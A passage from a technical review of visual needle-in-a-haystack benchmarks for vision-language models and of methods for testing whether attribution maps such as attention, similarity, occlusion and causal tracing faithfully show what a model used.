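Loss of detail may explain part of this. An 8 by 8 grid is 2,048 pixels wide, but Claude 3 Opus accepted at most 1,092, so each photograph was shrunk to about 136 pixels wide. In preliminary trials, Wang, Shi and colleagues had found that neither people nor models could reliably recognise these photographs at sizes below 256 pixels. Claude's 1.6% on a single 8 by 8 image is therefore weak evidence about its ability to search. GPT-4o's limit was 2,000 pixels, so loss of detail explains less of its score.

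A model could also recognise the right photograph in an 8 by 8 grid but miscount, writing column 5 instead of column 6. Printing a label beside each photograph would test this. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that labels might raise the scores, but they chose not to alter the images. Some models also failed to follow the reply format. CogVLM-17B gave the right image number in only 0.8% of samples with one 2 by 2 image, although the only possible number was 1.

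The last column of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use such a model for search. When the photograph was missing from the ten 4 by 4 images, GPT-4o still named a location in 98.7% of cases. When the photograph was present, GPT-4o never replied that it was missing, which gives an existence accuracy of 100%. The average of the two existence accuracies is 50.7%, about the same as random guessing. Some of the locations it named for missing photographs may be reasonable, since a caption about, for example, a man on a surfboard can easily fit another of the 160 everyday photographs. Even so, a user who doesn't know whether the images contain the photograph can't rely on the location the model gives.

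Models also did better on photographs in the corners of the grid than in the centre, and the difference was clearest for Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-Llama-3. Chew and colleagues found the reverse for CLIP models. The two results needn't conflict, because the corners are the easiest cells to name without counting. None of these models is newer than 2024, so the scores are useful for understanding the test but not for judging current systems.

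### One photograph among many

*Visual Haystacks* also uses COCO, but its questions are about what one photograph contains, not where that photograph is. A typical question is "For the image containing a truck, is there a dog?" Only one photograph in the haystack contains a truck, but some of the distractors contain a dog, so the model has to find the truck first. The benchmark has 1,000 questions and haystacks of 1 to 10,000 photographs. The largest haystacks use a subset of 100 questions.

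The benchmark balances the answers so that guessing scores 50%. A language model given only the questions scored 49.1%, which confirms that their wording doesn't reveal the answers. For comparison, the researchers used OWLv2, an object detector, to find the truck and then check the same photograph for a dog.

| System | 1 photograph (%) | 10 photographs (%) | 100 photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
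| OWLv2 detector | 90.2 | 86.9 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.4 | 71.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 |

A score of 57.4% sounds like more than half marks, but most of it is luck. Suppose the model finds the right photograph in a share *f* of cases and then does as well as it does with a single photograph, and guesses otherwise. If *A*₁ is its accuracy with one photograph and *A* its accuracy with many, then

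$$f=\frac{A-0.5}{A_1-0.5}$$

For Gemini 1.5 Pro this gives 57% with ten photographs and only 19% with a hundred. GPT-4o comes out at 56% and 16%.

This estimate assumes that a model that misses the truck guesses yes and no equally often, but it may not. A model that ignores the truck and just looks for a dog would score just as well with one photograph. With a hundred, it would nearly always find a dog and say yes, so its score would also fall towards 50%. The benchmark can't distinguish this model from one that searches for the truck and fails. Asking the model to also give the photograph's number would distinguish them.

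Another version of the test looks harder. It has two or three photographs with a truck, and asks whether any or all of them contain a dog. With a hundred photographs, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.0% on this version, almost ten points higher than on the original, because one photograph is often enough to answer the question. A model that finds one truck photograph with a dog can answer "yes" to the "any" question without finding the others, so a correct answer doesn't show that it found all the truck photographs.

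The needle's position in the sequence of photographs also affected the score, by up to 25% between the best and worst positions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when the needle came early, and GPT-4o did worst when it was in the middle. With up to five photographs, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and InternVL2 did best when the needle came last, next to the question. With larger haystacks, Qwen2-VL did best when it came near the beginning. These tests used the subset of 100 questions, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and only the large differences are reliable. The effect of position differed too much between models to support a single rule about where to put an important picture.

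Some newer models do better. *MMLongCite* (2025), a benchmark that also scores the evidence models cite for their answers, includes questions from *Visual Haystacks*. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.8% of them correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 73.3%. Among open models, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 55.6% and the 8-billion version 52.8%, both close to guessing. The larger Qwen3-VL did somewhat better at citing evidence, with a combined precision and recall score of 64.5 out of 100, which suggests it sometimes found the right photograph but still answered incorrectly.

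*Visual Haystacks* scores are easy to misread because researchers use very different haystack sizes. *Visual Tokens on Demand* (2026), for example, keeps at most 10 photographs per question. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores with 10 and 100 photographs differed by more than 14 points, so anyone comparing two results should check the haystack size first.

*ReToken* (2026) measures the search and the answer separately. It adds a step that picks out one photograph before Qwen3-VL-8B answers, and reports how often the pick is right. It also tests the model with only the right photograph, to show how accurate the answers would be if the search were perfect. With 50 photographs, the added step improved accuracy by over 20% in relative terms. Since the answering model stayed the same, it must have been losing at least that much accuracy by failing to find the photograph.

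### Digits, web pages and long documents

The LoCoVQA test in *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* uses handwritten digits as needles. A blind guess at one digit is right only 10% of the time, so a correct digit is better evidence that the model detected the needle than a correct yes or no. The answer gives the digit but not its location, so the tester learns about location indirectly, by moving the digit and measuring how the score changes.

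Other tests hide needles in material that mixes text and pictures. Document Haystack plants text or pictures in long documents, and MM-NIAH does something similar with web pages. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) describes MM-NIAH's two kinds of needle. A text needle is a short made-up fact, such as what a beacon on a hill is. A picture needle is a small image pasted inside one of the larger images on the page, and the model has to choose it from several candidates. A correct choice shows that the model recognised the picture, but the model doesn't have to say where it was.

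*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* adds a version in which the needle sentence appears as an image instead of text. The fact and the question stay the same, so the tester can see what changes when a model has to read the needle from pixels.

Top models now find most of these needles. On the MM-NIAH questions in *MMLongCite*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 95.8% and the large Qwen3-VL 77.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 21 points lower on *Visual Haystacks*, which suggests that finding things in images is not one general ability.

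### Do needle scores predict other abilities?

People often use needle tests as a quick check on whether a model can handle long inputs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this use in *MMLongBench* by running 46 models on five kinds of task with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The tasks were needle tests from *Visual Haystacks* and MM-NIAH, answering questions from retrieved encyclopedia passages, classifying pictures after seeing examples, summarising PDFs, and answering questions about long documents. They computed the rank correlation between tasks, where 1 again means that two tasks rank the models in the same order.

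No needle task correlated strongly with all the other tasks. *Visual Haystacks* had especially low correlations, and MM-NIAH's tasks of counting needles and reasoning about them stayed below 0.8 with several other kinds of task. Simple retrieval from web pages had a correlation of 0.93 with answering from retrieved passages, which also depends on finding the right piece of text, but it correlated only weakly with picture classification. Questions about long documents had the highest average correlation with the other categories, and Wang, Yu and colleagues recommend them as the best single substitute for the full set.

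Random variation in the scores can explain the low correlations for *Visual Haystacks*. On its questions about several needles, most models scored only slightly above 50%, and the researchers used 100 questions from each dataset. With so few questions, chance alone moves a score by about five points in either direction. The order of the models is therefore partly random, which weakens its correlation with other results. This makes the test a poor way to rank those 46 models, but the low correlations don't show that finding photographs is unrelated to the other skills.

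A high correlation between two tasks also doesn't necessarily mean that they draw on the same ability, because larger and newer models tend to be better at most things. The models in this study, which include GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are no longer current. Gemini 3 Pro scores close to 100% on MM-NIAH questions, so that test may now be too easy to rank the best models well.

### Small details in one dense image

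NiM-Benchmark and VisualNeedle test whether models can find small details in a single crowded image, so the search is again at the scale of a page. For *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected street views, dense documents, shop shelves, bookcases and maps. They looked through the full-resolution images for small details, such as the title of one book on a shelf, and wrote 300 questions about them. In 297 of the 300, the detail fills no more than 1% of the image. Models answer with words or phrases instead of choosing from a list, and none reached 10% when given the question without the image.

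The benchmark lets models zoom in. A model can specify a box, receive that part of the image at high resolution, and repeat this up to 100 times before answering. The researchers had marked the location of every detail, so they could also check whether any crop contained the whole detail. The table shows some of the nine models.

| Model | Whole image only (%) | With crops (%) | With blacked-out crops (%) | A crop contained the detail (%) |
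|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3 | 56.0 | 12.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1 | 48.0 | 13.3 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3 | 31.2 | 8.3 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 15.0 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 43.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.8 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 20.3 |

Zooming more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, but the weaker models gained little. Training a model to crop does not guarantee a gain either. DeepEyes, a small model trained for this kind of search, scored 9.0% without crops and 7.7% with them. Three people also answered each question, with free use of zoom and up to five minutes, and their majority answer was right 63.0% of the time.

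The scores are probably a few points too high. When an answer didn't match the reference exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether it meant the same thing. Human reviewers checked 1,800 answers and found 61 the automatic marking had wrongly accepted and only 3 it had wrongly rejected. They found no clear sign that Gemini favoured its own answers.

GPT-5.4's results show why finding and answering need separate scores. Its crops contained the detail in 77.0% of runs, about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but it answered correctly in only 31.2%, little more than half as often as Gemini. In at least 45.8% of all runs, then, GPT-5.4 had the detail in a crop and still answered wrongly. That is at least 59% of the runs in which a crop contained the detail. A test that scored only answers would have made GPT-5.4 look far worse than Gemini at search, even though many of its errors came after a crop already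 contained the detail.

A model can crop a region that contains the detail without noticing it. Even a crop of a quarter of the image counts as a success if the detail is somewhere inside. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro's second crop, a coarse quadrant, contained the target, but the model kept looking elsewhere and answered only after its eighth step. GPT-5.4 made almost ten more crops on average after the first one that contained the detail, which would make sense if it often failed to recognise the detail. Reporting the size of the smallest successful crop would give a stricter measure.

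The blacked-out crops test whether the models used what they found. The model can still see the whole image and ask for crops, but each crop comes back as a black rectangle of the right size. Eight of the nine models scored lower with black crops than with the whole image alone, and the ninth, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, scored about the same. On V* Bench, an older test of search for small objects, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 84.3% with black crops, compared with 97.4% with real ones. A model can usually answer V* Bench questions from the whole image, so it hardly needs the crop even when it crops exactly the right spot.

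Black rectangles might also confuse a model, so Chen and colleagues replaced each requested crop with a random part of the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 25.7%, compared with 16.3% without crops. When they kept the random parts from including the detail, its score fell to 13.3%. GPT-5.4's score fell from 23.7% to 10.3% with the same restriction. The extra accuracy from random crops therefore depended on the detail being in view, which is direct evidence that the models used it.

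## Does a map that lands on the needle show what the model used?

In the VisualNeedle experiments, accuracy fell when the researchers withheld the detail, so the models must have been using it. A localisation score involves no such comparison. It records whether the map peaks on the needle, and the model may or may not have relied on the needle to produce its output. That leaves four possible cases:

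| | The model used the needle | The model did not use the needle |
|---|---|---|
| **Map peaks on the needle** | The map is right about the place and about the reason | The map is right about the place but suggests a false reason |
| **Map peaks elsewhere** | The map misses evidence that drove the output | The map may be right about the reason, if it shows what the model used instead |

The benchmark's Accuracy metric gives a full score to both cases in the top row and zero to both in the bottom row. If a model ignores the needle and responds to a similar-looking word, a faithful map should peak on that word, and the benchmark will count that map as a miss.

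Models can detect evidence without using it in their answers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows images for which three models, including Qwen3-VL, answer that visible objects are absent or name the wrong colours with more than 99% confidence. In these examples, the encoder's output contains the evidence, but the answer hardly changes when the relevant region is removed. A map made from the encoder's output could therefore highlight exactly the right object even if the model didn't use it to answer.

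### The case against similarity maps

Zimmermann and Boussard note that visual tokens mix information from different parts of the page, so a high similarity at one patch may reflect something printed elsewhere. They also object that cosine similarity does not measure how changing the patch would affect the model's output.

Zimmermann and Boussard also warn against treating similarity as attention. Attention weights depend on learned transformations of the vectors, so two tokens can have similar vectors and still exchange little information. This is correct, but it counts against similarity maps only if attention is a better guide to what the model used. They list attention among the more faithful alternatives, but they also cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) as evidence that attention often fails to reflect which inputs matter.

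All of these objections apply to Gemma 3, which generates its answer without computing the similarities on the map. The objection about the output is much weaker for ColPali and ColQwen2, because their output is a score that adds up the highest similarity from each map.

The similarities even show how much each visual token mattered to the score. Suppose a program deletes visual token *j* from the page's stored vectors. The other vectors stay the same, so each query token that had *j* as its best match falls back on its second-best match. The score drops by exactly

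$$\Delta_j=\sum_{i:\,j\text{ is the best match of }i}\left(s_i^{(1)}-s_i^{(2)}\right)$$

where $s_i^{(1)}$ and $s_i^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest similarities for query token *i*. On the toy page about Kazakhstan's oil, patches A and B both have a peak of 0.96, so a heat map would give them the same colour. But deleting A lowers the score by 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16, and deleting B lowers it by 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68. The page's score depends about four times as much on B. Printing this drop next to the heat map would cost almost nothing, since it needs no further run of the network.

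Even a large drop in score may leave the ranking unchanged. If every page in the archive contains the word "offshore", that word may add a lot to each score without affecting which page ranks first.

The reply works for tokens but not for the pixels behind them. The map shows for certain that visual token 700 supplied the best match for "Kazakhstan", but the map alone doesn't show whether that token's vector came from the ink in patch 700, the word next to it or a heading at the top of the page. The objection about mixed context therefore still holds, and a reader who wants to know which marks on the page mattered has to change them and run the model again.

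Newer retrievers have the same gap. *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes two small search models that process image patches and text in a single network, without a separate vision encoder. Most layers let a token draw only on nearby tokens in the sequence, but every sixth layer and the last one let it draw on the whole input. The input also includes markers for the edges of the image and the ends of rows, which don't correspond to any location on the page. A similarity map made from these models' late-interaction scores would again show exactly which tokens matched the query but only suggest which parts of the page the model used.

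### Changing the image

An intervention test changes part of the input and measures the effect on the output. Covering a region tests whether it is necessary, and showing it alone tests whether it is sufficient. The two results can differ, as when an invoice prints its date in both the header and the footer. Either one is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the model can read the date from the other.

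Covering a region also does more than remove evidence. It puts an unfamiliar shape on the page, which might upset the model wherever it is. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), a study of medical images, deals with this by covering a random region of the same size as well, and subtracting its effect:

$$\text{specific effect}=\text{drop with the evidence covered}-\text{drop with the control region covered}$$

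For one set of questions with several highlighted regions, the control is a highlighted region that isn't the answer, so both versions have the same format. Another experiment replaces the image in six ways, including grey, noise, blur and a different image, to check that the results aren't specific to a blank image.

*Attend to Evidence* (2026) matches the covered region's shape as well as its area, on 1,000 examples. It also intervenes inside the model, suppressing attention to the evidence in one run and an equal amount of attention to other tokens in another. The paper trains models to attend to the right regions, and it includes these tests because attending to those regions doesn't establish that the model relies on them.

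Such controls are easy to build into a needle test. On a page of repeated words, the tester can replace the needle with another copy of the distractor, which removes the evidence without leaving a gap. The tester can then compare the effect with that of changing some other cell.

### Building a map from yes-or-no questions

*AnswerMap* (2026) uses sufficiency to make a map and necessity to check it. The method cuts the image into *K* horizontal and *K* vertical strips and shows the model each strip alone, asking whether the thing in question is present. It reads the model's scores *z* for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a probability:

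$$p=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Each cell of the map is the product of the probabilities for its row and its column, an operation called an outer product. The nine-cell page with "quiet" in the bottom left corner might give these made-up values:

| | Column 0 (0.80) | Column 1 (0.10) | Column 2 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 (0.05) | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
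| Row 1 (0.10) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Row 2 (0.90) | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Six questions produce nine cells. On an 8 by 8 grid, the method runs the model 16 times, compared with 65 for an occlusion map. It doesn't use the model's internal vectors, so it also works on commercial models whose first-word probabilities are available.

Asking about whole rows and columns takes fewer questions, but it can highlight regions that don't contain the word. If "quiet" also appears in the top right corner, the model confidently answers yes for rows 0 and 2 and columns 0 and 2, so the map highlights all four corners when only two contain the word. Very thin strips are also hard for the model to judge. Agreement between the map and the model's own pointing was best at six strips each way and nearly vanished at 40, when the strips on a 512-pixel image are about 13 pixels wide. That is roughly the width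 of a ColPali patch, so the method is unsuitable for finding a needle that fills a single patch. ColPali also can't answer the questions, because it doesn't generate text.

*AnswerMap* checks its maps with two tests. The agreement test has the model point to a described object and calculates the map's AUC at that point. The deletion test takes questions that the model answers correctly, greys out the map's eight highest cells out of 64, and asks the questions again. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and how they relate.

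| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed by deletion, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed by deletion, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no strips, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| T-MM, a gradient-based method | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, one selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Combining a 3 by 3 grid with a 5 by 5 grid, which also takes 16 questions, raised the agreement to 0.853. The map was flat and scored exactly 0.5 with a blank image, and it scored 0.475 with a different photograph, so the locations come from the image.

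Even when a map agrees with the point the model gives, that doesn't prove the model used that region to answer other questions. "Is the truck in this strip?" and "Point to the truck" are nearly the same question, so we would expect a model to answer them similarly. Neither answer shows what the model relies on when asked what is written on the truck. Occlusion and T-MM agree with the model's point about equally well, but on TextVQA, deleting the regions that occlusion selects changes 12 percentage points more answers than deleting those T-MM selects. The two tests use different images and questions, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support using agreement as a substitute for deletion.

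The deletion results are much better evidence of what the model used, but they don't show that the strips find the important region better than occlusion does. The gap on TextVQA is 4.6 points with 400 questions, which could be due to chance, and it is less than one point on the three other models tested. The strips' clear advantage is speed, as they take 0.41 seconds per map compared with 1.80 for occlusion.

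Deleting the map's region left nearly half of the TextVQA answers unchanged. Some of those questions probably didn't need the image. To find them, *AnswerMap* removed the whole image and checked whether the answer changed. Deleting the map's region changed 57.4% of answers to questions that needed the image and 22.0% of answers to those that didn't. In the second group, deleting a random region changed only 2.4%. A model may therefore use a region even when it could have given the same answer without any image, so removing the whole image doesn't always show whether the model used it.

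A model can also use a region of an image when the object it was asked about is absent. The researchers asked whether various objects were in a photograph and looked at the cases where the model wrongly answered yes. Deleting the map's region reversed 69.5% of these false answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Something in the region led the model to report an object that wasn't there. A benchmark that only scores hits on the true target cannot record this, but a user trying to understand the mistake would want to see that region.

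The paper also gives the model a close-up of the map's region and reports that this corrects half of its wrong answers on TextVQA. That is only 21 of 42 answers, and a random close-up corrected 16. Most of the improvement may come from having a second, enlarged view of any part of the image.

### Conflicting results on attention

The evidence on attention maps looks contradictory. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that attention separates the evidence from the rest of the image well, with an AUC of 0.84, but in *AnswerMap* attention scored below chance. *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (Xi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) linked attention on the relevant region to correct answers, while *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no link between the structure of attention and correctness.

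These studies measured different things:

| Study | Models | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Two small Gemma 4 models and one trained from them | Whether attention from the answer position is higher inside an annotated evidence box | AUROC 0.84 |
| *AnswerMap* | Qwen3-VL-4B | Whether attention in one layer is high at the model's own point | AUC 0.38 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen and LLaVA families | The relevant region's share of strong attention links between patches | 13.1% for correct answers, 4.2% for wrong ones |
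| Mann and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL | Whether concentrated attention goes with correct answers | Correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 |

The gap between 0.84 and 0.38 comes partly from the choice of model. With the same method, *AnswerMap* measured 0.634 for attention in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which is above chance.

The choice of layer matters at least as much. Vu and colleagues average over several layers, chosen because their attention best matched the evidence boxes on 100 separate questions. *Don't Blink* (2026) makes this kind of selection by calculating an AUROC for every layer and keeping a block of six around the best one. *AnswerMap* uses a single layer, selected on 200 examples, but that layer's AUC of 0.38 is lower than the 0.464 of the model's last layer, so 0.38 isn't the best that attention can reach in this model. The selection must have used a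 measure other than AUC, probably the correlation between the map's average position and the model's point, on which the selected layer does better. The 0.84 comes from layers picked for the property being tested, so readers shouldn't expect an arbitrary layer to score as high.

*AnswerMap* attributes the low score to attention sinks, a few tokens that take up most of the attention whatever the question. Sinks alone can't explain it. Vu and colleagues also found them, and in their main task 10% to 13% of the image tokens received 86% to 91% of the attention. Suppose that 13% of the tokens outside the evidence are sinks and always outrank it, while the evidence outranks everything else. The AUC, which depends only on the order of the values, is then 0.87, but the evidence could receive no more than 14% of the total attention. The same map can therefore score very well on AUC and very poorly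 on energy share.

Nor is it safe to dismiss sinks as noise. When Vu and colleagues blocked these tokens, the answers of all three models changed.

Xi and colleagues' percentages are the relevant region's share of the links between image patches, where two patches are linked if the attention score between them is at least 0.1. They reflect how patches exchange information with each other and don't directly measure how the answer draws on them. Object size could also affect the comparison between correct and wrong answers, because a large object covers more patches, which tends to give it more links, and is usually easier to recognise. The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the region's share of the image's area for correct and wrong answers.

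Across 3,090 questions, Mann and colleagues measured how concentrated the attention was, using its entropy and the number of separate clusters. A tight cluster on the wrong object counts as concentrated, so the near-zero correlations don't conflict with Xi and colleagues' result. But they are evidence against the common habit of trusting an answer more because its heat map looks sharp. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations on the same questions, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

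The attention weights contained some information about whether an answer was correct. A classifier trained on the weights from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725, but a simple classifier on a single layer's hidden vectors reached 0.956. Covering the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. This suggests that the models needed something in those patches, but the size of the effect is hard to judge without knowing how much accuracy drops when a random 30% is covered.

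The findings are compatible, because attention in well-chosen layers can often fall on the evidence and still be a poor predictor of whether the answer is right. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing attention on the target with attention on background windows of the same size. Its training method strengthened attention on the target, but that attention wasn't enough for a correct answer.

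An attention map doesn't show whether the model needs that attention pattern to answer. Xi and colleagues replaced the attention scores with random noise in some of the attention heads (the parallel sets of attention weights within a layer), which they chose by trying several options. LLaVA-OneVision's average over a broad set of tests went from 66.8% to 67.8%, so the original pattern in those heads can't have been important to its answers. When they added noise to every head in the same layers, the average fell to 30.1%. Some attention is therefore essential, and a heat map averaged over all heads and layers mixes it with attention that noise could replace.

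### Which attention heads does the model need?

Each of those parallel sets of weights is called an attention head. Researchers often look for "visual heads" by planting a target in a known region of the image and ranking the heads by how much attention they send there. This is a localisation test applied to parts of the model. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) checked whether it picks out heads that the model uses.

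They worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and selected its top 100 heads in 12 ways. They varied the type of question, the images (comic panels or photographs) and where they read the attention (from the question's words, the last token of the prompt or the generated answer). Selections from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Typically, 84 heads stayed the same when they changed the images, 55 when they changed the type of question, and only 49 when they changed where they read the attention. About half of the supposed visual heads therefore depend on that last choice, which many users of attention maps never think about.

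To test whether the selected heads were necessary, Kadir and Sonntag stopped them from attending to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about a photograph. They measured the drop in the probability of the right answer, then subtracted the drop for a photograph that showed none of the options. The two selections with the clearest effect were both made using requests such as "Find the truck" and attention read from the request's own words. Blocking these heads lowered the probability by about 0.12. Blocking random sets of heads from the same layers had almost no effect, and none of the 250 random sets matched either selection. No selection based on the last token had a larger effect than its random controls.

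Steering, the other test, forces the heads to attend to a chosen region. The model saw four photographs in a grid, and Kadir and Sonntag directed the heads first to the photograph with the right answer and then to a wrong one. The score is the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two conditions. None of the 12 selections of heads steered the model better than its random controls. If enough heads are forced to attend to one photograph, it seems to matter little which heads they are. So even when steering a set of heads changes the answer, that doesn't show that the model normally relies on them.

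The random sets also varied enormously. The 12 selections scored between −0.30 and 0.17 on steering, while individual random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. A researcher who compared a selection with a single random set could have found a large advantage or a large disadvantage, depending on the draw. The statistics show why one control is too few. If *b* of *R* random sets score at least as high as the selection, then

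$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With one random set, the lowest possible *p* is 0.5, even if the selection outperforms that set. With 20 sets it is 0.048, and with 250 it is 0.004. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier papers on visual heads each relied on a single random set.

The necessity test blocks the whole image, so it shows that the heads carry visual information but not which region it comes from. Its result fits an experiment by Vu and colleagues on Gemma 4 models. Cutting the question's words off from the image lowered the answer's probability by 25% to 35%, while cutting off random words lowered it by only 3% to 6%. In both studies, much of the visual information seems to reach the answer through the question. A map of attention from the last token, taken after that transfer, may show the right object but miss the step at which the model picked up the evidence.

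### Restoring one visual token at a time

Causal tracing looks for the visual tokens that carry the information behind an output. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to vision encoders, beginning with CLIP. They ran the model on a clean image and a corrupted one, and recorded how well each matched a description such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Then they ran the corrupted image again, but replaced the vector of one token in one layer with its value from the clean run. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that comes back:

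$$\Gamma=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A Γ near 1 means that restoring this one vector repairs almost all of the damage. If the important tokens lay on the described object, Γ should be higher for patches that overlap the object's box. Kumar S and colleagues measured this overlap by IoU and found that its correlation with Γ was only 0.062 over 100 examples in CLIP. In six larger models, the correlation stayed between about −0.02 and 0.09 with two kinds of corruption, although most of these models had at least some tokens with a strong effect.

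The researchers conclude that causally important tokens often lie outside the target. This is hard to judge from IoU, their measure of overlap, because one patch is much smaller than most objects and so has a low IoU with the target's box even when it lies entirely inside. Their main example is a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of 0.049, which they present as having little overlap. But a patch wholly inside a box of about 20 patches would have an IoU of 1/20 = 0.05. Box size also varies between images, which will weaken the correlation if it pools all of them. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would have been a better measure. Several other highly ranked tokens had no overlap with the box, so the finding doesn't rest on this example alone.

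One would expect tokens like these if the encoder moves information away from the patch where it entered. They support Zimmermann and Boussard's point about mixed context. They also mean that a map can miss the needle's patch and still highlight the token that mattered.

A planted needle would make the experiment cleaner because the two pages would differ in only one word. The clean page would contain "quiet" among copies of "noisy", and the corrupted page would have "noisy" in every cell. The tester could restore ColPali's visual tokens from the clean page one at a time and record how much of the score for "quiet" returned. The needle fills a known patch, so the tester would compare the results with that patch instead of a box. If restoring the neighbouring patch's token brought back most of the score, a map that peaked on that neighbour would show where the model had stored the evidence.

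## Can a test be built in which the model's reasons are known?

A tester who plants a needle knows where the evidence is, but the model may rely on something else to reach its answer. A map that faithfully shows what the model used should then miss the needle. For example, if every overdue invoice in an archive has a red stamp, a retriever may learn to match the query "overdue" to the stamp instead of the printed word.

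General models do take such routes. *Chimera* (2025) tested 15 open vision-language models on questions about diagrams. On questions meant to test whether the models recognised what a diagram showed, some did about as well without the diagram, using only the question and the answer options. If an answer doesn't depend on the diagram, a map has no correct region to highlight.

To score faithfulness, a tester must control how the model reaches its answer as well as where the evidence is in the image. Researchers have done this by changing the network so that some inputs cannot affect a given output, and by training models on data where one rule gives the right answer and others lead to errors.

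### Cutting the connections

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele proposed the Grid Pointing Game in 2021 for image classifiers. The tester arranges photographs of different classes in an *n* by *n* grid and makes a heat map for one class. The score is the energy share of that class's cell, with negative values set to zero. A uniform map scores 1/*n*², which is 0.25 for a 2 by 2 grid. Testers use only photographs that the classifier recognises with at least 99% confidence when shown alone, so each cell should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

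Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, object that other cells can influence the output. In their example, a grid has dogs of two breeds in opposite corners. The classifier can tell the dogs apart when each is shown alone, but in the grid the second dog also affects the score for the first breed, because the two share features. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be accurate but still lose points.

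In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) test attribution maps on a grid of photographs. They pass each photograph through the network's convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own classification head, which receives features from that cell only. The output for the top left cell therefore cannot depend on any pixel outside it, and a map for that output that highlights pixels elsewhere is certainly wrong. They also repeat the top left class in the bottom right corner, to catch methods that highlight everything of the right class whether or not the output depends on it. They note that covering a cell would give a weaker guarantee, since the network could still respond to the shape and position of the cover.

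Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class, because it averages gradients over the whole grid. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image, also did poorly, because pixels outside the cell get credit whenever the same mask shows them together with pixels inside it. Gradient methods were close to perfect, but they could hardly have failed, since the gradient of an output with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. When applied to the input image in the ordinary Grid Pointing Game, the same methods put positive values outside the right cell almost as often as inside it. The disconnected test catches definite errors but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether the values inside the right cell are correct.

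A similar test would be easy to build for ColPali. The tester would encode each cell of a needle page as a separate image and compare the query with all the resulting visual tokens. A peak on one cell's token could then come only from that cell. However, patches in different cells would no longer exchange information, as they do in real use.

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found a different problem with the Grid Pointing Game. They built two final layers for the same network that give identical probabilities for every image. This is possible because the probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. For the same grid and class, the heat map's localisation score was 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other. Two models' localisation scores may therefore differ even when the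 models classify images identically. Gairola and colleagues recommend training the final layer with binary cross-entropy, a loss function that also constrains the overall level of the class scores.

### Scenes drawn for the purpose

Other tests leave the network intact and control the images. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) rendered scenes of three to ten coloured solids on a grey surface. For a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the map should fall on that sphere. They trained a network that answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly, then compared ten explanation methods. The average energy share on the right object was 0.85 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and 0.09 for Grad-CAM.

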